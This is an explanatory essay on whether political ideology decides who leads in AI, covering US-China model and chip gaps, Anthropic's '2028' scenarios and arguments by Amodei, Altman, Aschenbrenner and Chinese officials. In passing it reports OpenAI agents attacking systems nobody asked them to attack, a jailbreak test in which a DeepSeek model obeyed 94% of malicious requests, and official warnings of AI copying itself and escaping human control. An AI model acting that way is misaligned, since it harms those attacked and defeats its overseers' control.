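# Does political ideology decide who leads in AI and how AI is used?

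## What it means to say that ideology decides the AI race

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI development as a contest for strategic advantage. The United States is a liberal democracy, with competitive elections and courts that can overrule the government, while China is a one-party state under the Communist Party. Many American politicians and company leaders conclude that the winner's political system will determine how people and governments use AI. Their critics answer that the technology, the pressure of competition and the quality of a country's institutions matter more than what its government believes.

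People who say that ideology decides the race usually make three claims at once:

- Claim A: a country's political system affects whether it leads in AI.
- Claim B: a lead in AI turns into economic and military power.
- Claim C: the leader's ideology determines how it uses that power.

All three appear within a few pages of *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude and competes with the Chinese developers it writes about. The paper credits the American lead partly to "an exceptionally innovative ecosystem of companies in democratic nations", which relies on A. It expects AI to "alter the balance of power among nations", which is B. It also argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears "will shape the rules and norms" for its use, which is close to C.

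The conclusion depends on B and C, but not on A. If B is false, because rivals copy every advance within weeks or because better models add little to an economy or an army, the leader has no special power and its beliefs matter no more than anyone else's. If C is false, any government with the lead would do much the same things with it, so it hardly matters who wins. But if A is false, and the United States leads by luck or because chip designers happened to settle in California, the leader's ideology could still shape how the world uses AI. A believer in democracy would even have more cause for worry, since nothing about democracy would then secure the lead. And even if A is true and free societies do produce better AI research, that has no great consequence for anyone else unless both B and C are also true.

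### Ideology, regime type and institutions

"Political system" can mean at least three things. Ideology is the set of beliefs a government professes about who should rule and for what purpose. Regime type is how a country chooses and removes its rulers, and ranges from liberal democracy to one-party autocracy. Institutions are the working rules and bodies that constrain or enable power, such as courts, elections, firms, universities and armies.

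Ideology, regime type and economic institutions tend to go together, but China's economic institutions changed enormously while its regime type stayed the same. The Communist Party has ruled the mainland since 1949. Under Mao Zedong it abolished private farming, moved peasants into communes and, with the Great Leap Forward of 1958, brought on a famine that killed tens of millions. Under Deng Xiaoping, from 1978, the same party let households farm for profit and opened special zones to foreign investors. Whether the ideology changed is arguable. The party kept Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought in its constitution but replaced class struggle with economic growth as its main task. So either one ideology supported two opposite sets of policies, or the ideology changed while the regime type did not. In either case, an observer could not have predicted the policies from the label "communist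 one-party state".

Ideology is decisive for an outcome if changing only the ideology, while keeping the technology and institutions the same, would change that outcome. For example, the police in a country might be able to run face recognition cheaply, with no court able to stop them. If a government with different beliefs would have left the cameras off, ideology was decisive. If any government in that position would have turned them on, the low cost and the lack of a court that could intervene explain the result. Ideology can be decisive for one use of AI and not another, even within the same country. It might determine whom the police watch but have no effect on how the army guides its missiles.

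The test holds institutions fixed, so it leaves out ideology's earlier role in creating them, since governments build institutions partly out of conviction. In Deng's reforms, for example, leaders' new beliefs took effect through new rules for farms and ports, and it is hard to say how much of the later growth to credit to the beliefs alone. The problem is smaller over a short period, such as the 2026 to 2028 span of Anthropic's scenarios, because in two years a government works largely with the courts, firms and armies it already has.

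The usual evidence for claim C also falls short of the test. Suppose researchers found that elected governments use AI more gently on their own citizens. Elections and judges might explain this, with professed beliefs adding little. In that case, a democracy that lost its judges would stop using AI so gently, even if it professed the same beliefs as before.

### How far ahead the United States is

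Claim B depends on the size and kind of lead. A government with a three-month lead has much less time to turn it into power than one with a two-year lead.

People usually judge who leads in AI by who builds frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given date. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index to compare models. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The data run to about the end of 2025.

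Most of the 2026 estimates compare open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that open source is a stricter term, which also requires the training data and code. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough proxy for China's lag behind the United States. The proxy is imperfect because Chinese companies keep some of their models closed and American companies release some open ones.

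At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, which published the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when the model appeared in October, it overtook Meta's Muse Wonder and two other Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a version of DeepSeek V4.1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models take to reach scores that the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. China therefore leads among models that anyone can download.

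Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models during 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October, could break into simulated networks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, and the institute thinks its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held. The measured gap also depends on the choice of questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten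 on private ones. The private figure probably deserves more trust, because developers can train on public questions, by design or by accident.

The American lead in December 2026 is therefore probably three to seven months, and possibly more on tests that outsiders haven't seen. Anthropic wants a much longer lead. Its paper describes the American advantage in May as "at least several months" and sets a target of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

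The gap between American and Chinese models can look different when it is measured in scores rather than months. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). That month, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By 8 December, no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. The best, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January.

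Part of that fall comes from a change in the test. The testing firm's new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and more than half to complex, multi-step tasks, and Chinese models do worse on both. But part of the fall is real. Huxiu notes that in little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. That gap is roughly consistent with Raschka's 93-day lag, because when the best score rises seven points in little over a month, a country three months behind is well over 15 points behind. This matters for claim B because the gap in what the models can do can grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

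### Chips and borrowed capability

The American advantage in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. These projections of two companies' output are a poor guide to how much compute each country has. Nvidia sells to buyers around the world, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers get round American export controls by using smuggled Nvidia chips and renting data centres in Southeast Asia. Another estimate in the same paper is that the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened those controls. The estimates differ widely, but all of them show an American lead.

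Anthropic attributes Chinese models' ability to stay within months of the frontier to talent, smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). It accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its own progress. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports the company's statement that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, owed its gains to an original architecture, and adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Chinese progress is not all copying, but it is not strong evidence, because a developer could still train on answers it had collected earlier. Anthropic and Moonshot also each have a commercial interest in their own account.

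The disagreement bears on claim A. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that derives from the United States (smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models). They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, but their division also shows why the gap can't be used to compare the two political systems. If much of China's capability comes from the United States, three to seven months understates the difference between what the two countries can do alone. But there is also evidence of homegrown capability. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for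 AI models, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

### What counts as leading

So far "lead" has meant better models or more chips, but other measures give different answers. According to Caixin Global's April summary (2026) of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the United States led in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, at $286 billion, while China led in publications and robots. The Index put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's earlier figure was lower. Percentages like these depend on the scale of the test, and they do not show how many months ahead a country is or how much power it has.

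Another measure is how many competitive AI companies a country has. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens in China with competitive models, so China could lose one or two without dropping out of the race.

The race can also be judged by how AI is used. Gul describes China as more concerned with practical applications and with spreading AI through its economy, while American companies aim for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. Although Huxiu reports bad news for Chinese companies in the rankings, it credits them with a continuing lead in video generation and in using AI in industry and consumer products.

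It is harder to tell who leads in adoption abroad. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of all traffic on OpenRouter within a year of their first release, but Anthropic points out that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Chinese models used to have a price advantage, but that has begun to change. According to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per test task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 15 points higher.

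Which of these leads matters most depends on how AI turns into power, which is what claim B is about. If power goes to whoever first builds a system far beyond the rest, the lead in models matters most. If AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology whose benefits come as factories and offices learn to use it, then the speed of adoption matters more, and a country could be second in models and still gain more power from AI. Anthropic ranks model intelligence first among four fronts of competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. But it accepts that faster adoption at home and cheap exports could give China advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit".

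## The case that democracies must lead in AI

The best-known arguments for a long American lead come from people who build AI systems or used to. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher. All three hold the democratic-lead view, that democracies must lead in AI because the leader's political system will shape its use. None of them sets the view out as a list of premises, but in its strongest form it has five:

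1. Powerful AI lets rulers control a population without relying on people to enforce their orders.
2. The first country to reach a new AI capability has it to itself for a time.
3. Countries that lead in AI set the rules and standards that others follow.
4. An early lead grows, and may become permanent.
5. A democracy is less likely than an autocracy to abuse the power that such a lead brings.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that it matters which political system leads. Together with premise 5, they imply that the leader should be a democracy.

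Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, but they are mostly forecasts about AI systems more powerful than today's. Premise 5 is partly empirical, because researchers can compare how governments behave, and partly a judgement about which uses of power count as abuse. None of the premises is that democracies are better at developing AI, so the argument does not need claim A.

### How the premises work

A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd needs troops willing to do it. In Moscow in August 1991, soldiers and KGB officers refused to storm the parliament building, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within three days. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that autocracies have always been limited by how far people will go in treating others inhumanely, and that AI would remove this limit. Such refusals have not always stopped a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, General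 Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the army found other officers who would.

The loss of human enforcers is not by itself a reason to want an American lead. A Chinese government a year behind would get the same tools a year later and could use them the same way at home. Amodei accepts this. He describes a world split into rival spheres, in which no power can conquer the others but each can repress its own people. An American lead would help people in China only if Washington could keep the tools from Beijing or had enough leverage to restrain their use.

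Anthropic's example of sole access is its own model Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. The advantage is real but can be short. In Britain's hacking tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about four months behind Anthropic. Whether a four-month lead is long enough depends on what a government can do in that time, and Anthropic thinks a regime could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

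The premise about rules is the least developed. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, presented the choice as whether democratic or authoritarian values would set the standard for AI. The most likely mechanism is commercial, since countries that run their economies on American models and data centres also take on the limits that American companies build into them. But a country can set rules without leading. The size of the European Union's market was enough to make its 2016 data protection law a model for laws around the world, even though Europe had few of the large internet companies the law regulated.

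A lead in AI could grow because AI helps to build AI. According to Anthropic, more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models then help to develop their successors. Smuggled chips and distillation help rivals catch up, so by Anthropic's account the lead compounds only if the leader can keep its advances to itself. Anthropic expects the contest to continue, and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

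Aschenbrenner offers the most careful defence of democracy, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts competition and the correction of errors more than any one plan. Voters can remove an elected government that misuses AI, but nobody could remove a dictator whose army and police were robots programmed to obey him, even if his mistakes were obvious. This argument supports democratic government and its institutions more than an ideology, and it does not support a government that calls itself democratic but controls the courts and the vote count.

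### Three versions from 2024

Altman made the argument in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, which Ma (2024) quotes at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". He added, "There is no third option." He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to share user data, and could develop new cyberweapons.

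Altman proposed that an American-led coalition tighten security around its AI, build many more data centres and power plants, set export controls and foreign investment rules, and create bodies to agree on norms. He also endorsed claim A, crediting the American lead to a political system that had "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics". His two futures leave out many other possibilities, such as Amodei's world of rival spheres or a close race in which several countries have similar systems and none can dictate terms.

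Aschenbrenner put the military case more strongly. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap of 20 to 30 years in weapons can decide a war, but the claim that such a short lead in AI would open that gap depends on his forecast about the automated scientists.

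Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. He expected that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development, while a two-year lead would let it slow down when it needed to. Once it was clear that America would win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs" in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. Under that deal, the Communist Party would keep its power at home, presumably with AI to enforce it. His plan therefore protects Americans from Chinese power but does little for the people he describes as most exposed to an all-seeing police state. He also acknowledged that whoever was behind would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres before the gap widened.

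Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, is more ambitious about spreading democracy. It proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips, delays its adversaries' access to them, and gains a clear, if temporary, advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better to stop competing with the coalition. At best, he thinks, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democratic predominance that followed the Cold War.

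In the same essay, Amodei concedes that he sees "no strong reason" to think AI inherently favours democracy and peace. If anything, he worries that it helps autocrats, who depend on propaganda and surveillance. But he thinks this could reverse if democracies controlled the most powerful systems. They could counter foreign propaganda and offer people under censorship AI services that their governments couldn't block. Dissidents might then get help from an AI better at organising protest than Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. If so, AI's effect on political freedom depends on who controls the most powerful systems first. That is a stronger reason for democracies to want a lead than a belief that AI is inherently democratic. The effect would also depend on how the coalition used its power.

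### What Amodei fears from autocracies, and from democracies

By January 2026 Amodei had worked out the threat in much more detail. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks what a government could do with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a huge number of AI systems working together at the level of the best human experts. Amodei worries most about four uses:

- Autonomous weapons: a swarm of armed drones could defeat a foreign army and also follow every citizen at home.
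- Surveillance: AI could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so outright.
- Propaganda: an AI companion that had known someone for years could change their opinions on almost anything.
- Strategy: a "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and how to combine the other three.

He then ranks the possible culprits. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are strong in AI come second, autocracies with large data centres but no frontier models third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He considers access to AI, existing political power and a record of repression. If he considered only regime type, the autocracies with data centres would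 rank above the democracies.

Amodei warns that democracies could also misuse AI, and this is the most important qualification made by anyone who holds the view. Laws and customs normally stop a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those safeguards, and Amodei thinks some democracies are already losing them. He calls democracies armed with AI an "immune system", which protects the body but can also attack it. Part of the reason to trust a democracy with an army is that its soldiers might refuse an unlawful order, so replacing human enforcers with AI weakens premise 5 as well as supporting premise 1.

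Amodei would limit what democracies may do with AI. He would entirely rule out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. He argues that American law may not be enough to prevent this, because the government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution, and AI could now transcribe and analyse them all. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategists under close oversight, since he thinks democracies need them for defence, but he fears that a handful of people could one day run a drone army alone. He also wants an international taboo that would treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

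Amodei answers two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter any conqueror, however good its AI. He isn't sure they would, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry the missiles or disable the satellites that detect a launch, and a country might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. The second objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. He agrees, but argues that only a country with comparably powerful AI could build those defences.

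The essay's practical proposal is to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China. Amodei expects this to gain a few years at most, because China will eventually make enough chips of its own. Democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he had said that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its own systems safe. The present American lead is three to seven months, so six months of extra care would use up most or all of it. This is a large part of why Amodei wants a longer lead.

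### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes how a government might get that longer lead. It presents two versions of 2028 that differ in what the US government does beforehand. In the good one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and promotes American AI abroad. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell almost only to a narrow group of autocracies. More countries want to join the American side, the best researchers keep moving to where the leading work is, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing in talks on trade and AI governance. Anthropic expects each of these gains to reinforce the others.

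In the bad scenario, the controls still have loopholes, and Chinese companies stay close to the frontier. The Chinese government puts their models to use in the economy and the army faster than the United States does with its slightly better ones. Chinese hackers break into infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build many cheap data centres in poorer countries using older chips, which gives Beijing influence over those markets.

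Anthropic's summary warns that Chinese firms might overtake American ones, but in its bad scenario their models are "only a few months behind", roughly where they are in December 2026. So Anthropic is worried about today's gap lasting until AI is far more powerful, and it is arguing for a large lead, not just for staying ahead. The scenarios are hard to use as evidence for that, because the good one combines a longer lead in models with faster adoption, more exports and better cyber defences, and any of the four might account for most of the benefit.

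The paper also has no third scenario in which the United States gets its 24-month lead and uses it badly. Anthropic thinks countries compete on four fronts, and the one closest to this problem is resilience, meaning political stability through the economic disruption that AI may cause. Anthropic calls resilience important but doesn't pursue it in the paper.

*2028* also makes a safety argument: if two countries are level in AI, companies in both will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common method of getting round models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94%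 of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These differences in company practice are real, but one-party rule may not have caused them. Younger companies with less money might also test less, and new regulation could change the figures quickly.

### The September passage on China

In January, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI development or even slow it substantially, but by September he wanted to slow it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still limits how much he would slow development because of China. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his position, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. A government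 that slowed development further would give China the lead.

In a short passage defending this limit, Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He expects Chinese projects to risk AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, a risk "that US companies are carefully preventing". He argues that even if the Chinese systems stayed under control, China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Repression inside China, which was so prominent in January, is not part of his argument here.

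The claim about careful American companies fits badly with Amodei's statement in the same essay that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American developers may still be safer than Chinese ones, but he would need to show by how much. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the argument about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would remain a weapon that China could control.

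### The national version

Donald Trump's message that same week was "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*. One aim of his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, is "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that other countries would build on. The goal is American advantage, through first access, a growing lead, and exports that make other countries dependent on American products. This argument doesn't depend on any difference between how democracies and autocracies use AI.

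Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues more fully for the national version. During the Cold War, the United States could catch up with the Soviet Union in missiles by building more of them. AI is different, he argues, because a country with better AI can use it to build the next generation faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says a country could lose a lead "that is never recoverable". Thiessen calls the rival "Communist China", but his reasoning would apply equally to a democratic rival. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also endorses Trump's slogan.

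Wanting democracies to lead in AI is different from wanting the United States to lead. If Japan or France overtook the United States, supporters of a democratic lead should be fairly relaxed, while supporters of an American lead would count it as a defeat. If the United States kept its lead but stopped holding free elections, supporters of an American lead would still count that as winning, but supporters of a democratic lead would lose their reason for wanting it to lead.

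In practice the two camps often want the same things. Anthropic praises the administration's export drive and, in its good scenario, describes American AI as the backbone of the world economy. The camps can disagree over sales to China, because someone who mainly wants American companies to sell more would want Chinese customers too. Some people defend selling chips there by arguing that America wins when the world runs on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

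### Who gains from the argument

Several people who make the case for a democratic lead would profit from the policies they propose. Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models and limiting their access to chips both protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors. Altman called for more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing down, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had made a profit for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder, a news site, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Brose's company, Anduril, sells the kind of weapons he says America must not fall behind in.

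These interests don't make the argument false. Whether AI can replace police officers, or whether a one-year lead would grow, doesn't depend on who is asking. Some of Amodei's proposals also run against his company's interest. For example, he lists AI companies among the threats and calls for closer scrutiny of them. The interests matter most where outsiders have to take a company's word. Premise 4 depends heavily on how much Anthropic's models speed up its own research, which Anthropic knows more about than almost anyone. That figure needs the most care because the argument relies on it and it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

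## Chinese official views, and the claim that a one-party state can govern AI better

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both base their plans partly on what they expect the Chinese government to do with AI. Chinese leaders say publicly that they want to spread AI through the whole economy, depend less on foreign technology and keep the Communist Party in charge. They also warn about several of the dangers that worry Amodei, including AI that escapes human control. These positions come from public documents, which are better evidence of a government's priorities than of what it keeps secret, and officials wrote some of them for foreign audiences.

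### A policy of adoption

China's main domestic AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council (2025), announced in August 2025. The policy aims for more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though it doesn't explain how to measure take-up. Most of the instructions are practical. Ministries and provinces are to promote AI for breeding crops, running factories, caring for the elderly and handling bids for public contracts. They are also to use it in police early-warning systems and to monitor the internet. The policy's technical goals include more efficient models, better chips and very large computing clusters, but it never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

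The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published a month earlier, sets out China's proposals for the rest of the world. The plan would make the United Nations the main forum for AI governance, help poorer countries build data centres, encourage open-source software and remove barriers to technology. It also calls for governments to assess risks and develop a system for testing AI, but it proposes no inspectors and no limits on what anyone may build. Its principle of respect for national sovereignty would leave each government free to write its own rules, including rules on censorship.

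At the same annual conference in July 2026, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He announced that a World AI Cooperation Organization had begun work in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. An accompanying plan aims to improve access to computing power and increase the supply of good data, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

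### The dangers Chinese officials describe

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an article on AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator, as Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reprinted his list of six risks, in this order:

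- Political security: "hostile forces" can use deepfakes and AI-written posts to spread rumours cheaply, which threatens China's political system and its ideology.
- Cyberattacks: American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit flaws in software.
- Espionage: foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak them by typing sensitive information into foreign AI products.
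- Monopoly: countries with a technical lead use blacklists and export controls to hold others back.
- Social order: opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, and it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision.
- War: armies with better algorithms can find and hit targets more precisely, as in the American and Israeli war on Iran.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control, and Chen's first item fits that well. But a security minister would probably put political security first in any list, so Chen's putting it first is weak evidence about the rest of the government.

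Other officials have paid more attention to loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a September 2024 government safety framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, guidelines for AI agents told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and gave users the final say over an agent's decisions.

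The strongest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

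The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. It recommends red lines and emergency plans, but also room for industry to experiment, and it suggests that countries begin by cooperating on uncontroversial matters such as weather warnings and disaster relief. It doesn't call for anyone to slow down. 新华社's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), the state news agency's commentary on Xi's speech, had taken the same position in July, saying that keeping AI controllable does not mean putting AI development in shackles.

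### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

There is little public sign that China is racing, in the sense of having a government plan to build superintelligence before anyone else. AI+ measures success by adoption. In the article that Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" but describes China's own policy as "application-oriented". Rapley (2025) contrasts an American strategy of maximisation, which aims for an uncontested lead in a new technology, with a Chinese strategy of optimisation, in which provinces compete to support large numbers of local firms.

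Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The post gives the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet systems far beyond it. One exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who told a company conference in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

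A government short of chips would probably emphasize applying AI, whatever its long-term goal. A country with a small share of the world's AI computing power can still put AI in its factories, but it will struggle to win a contest that depends on the largest training runs. If China had as many chips as the United States and still used most of them in industry, that would be much better evidence of a different goal.

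For the argument that democracies should lead in AI, the Chinese government's intentions may matter less than Chinese companies' progress. Chinese models are only three to seven months behind American ones, so China could reach superintelligence soon after the United States without having set out to. Intentions matter more for a possible agreement between the two countries, because a government that mainly wants reliable AI in hospitals and factories gives up less by limiting self-improving systems than one that has staked its future on them. Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", though neither government has published much detail.

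### The Chinese case against American dominance

Chinese officials have long accused the United States of "hegemony", by which they mean using its power to impose its interests and values on other countries. In AI, they accuse Washington of using national security as an excuse to keep the technology for itself. Chen's fourth risk is that a leading country does this by blacklisting foreign companies, restricting exports, dominating industry standards and keeping its best models closed. 青原 adds that certain countries form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, export a single set of values and ignore what poorer countries want. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Xi says that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and that no country should put its own security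 above everyone else's.

*中国AI威胁论*, by 谢 (2026), a researcher at a foreign ministry think tank, makes the most detailed argument. A Reuters report had linked Chinese robot competitions to military research, suggesting that China was preparing humanoid robots for war. 谢 points out that Reuters found no evidence of armed humanoids in service with Chinese forces, and that the US Army was studying similar machines. Anthropic, whose chief executive warns about a Chinese lead, also works with American security agencies. 谢 asks whether the danger lies in how a country uses a technology or simply in which country has it.

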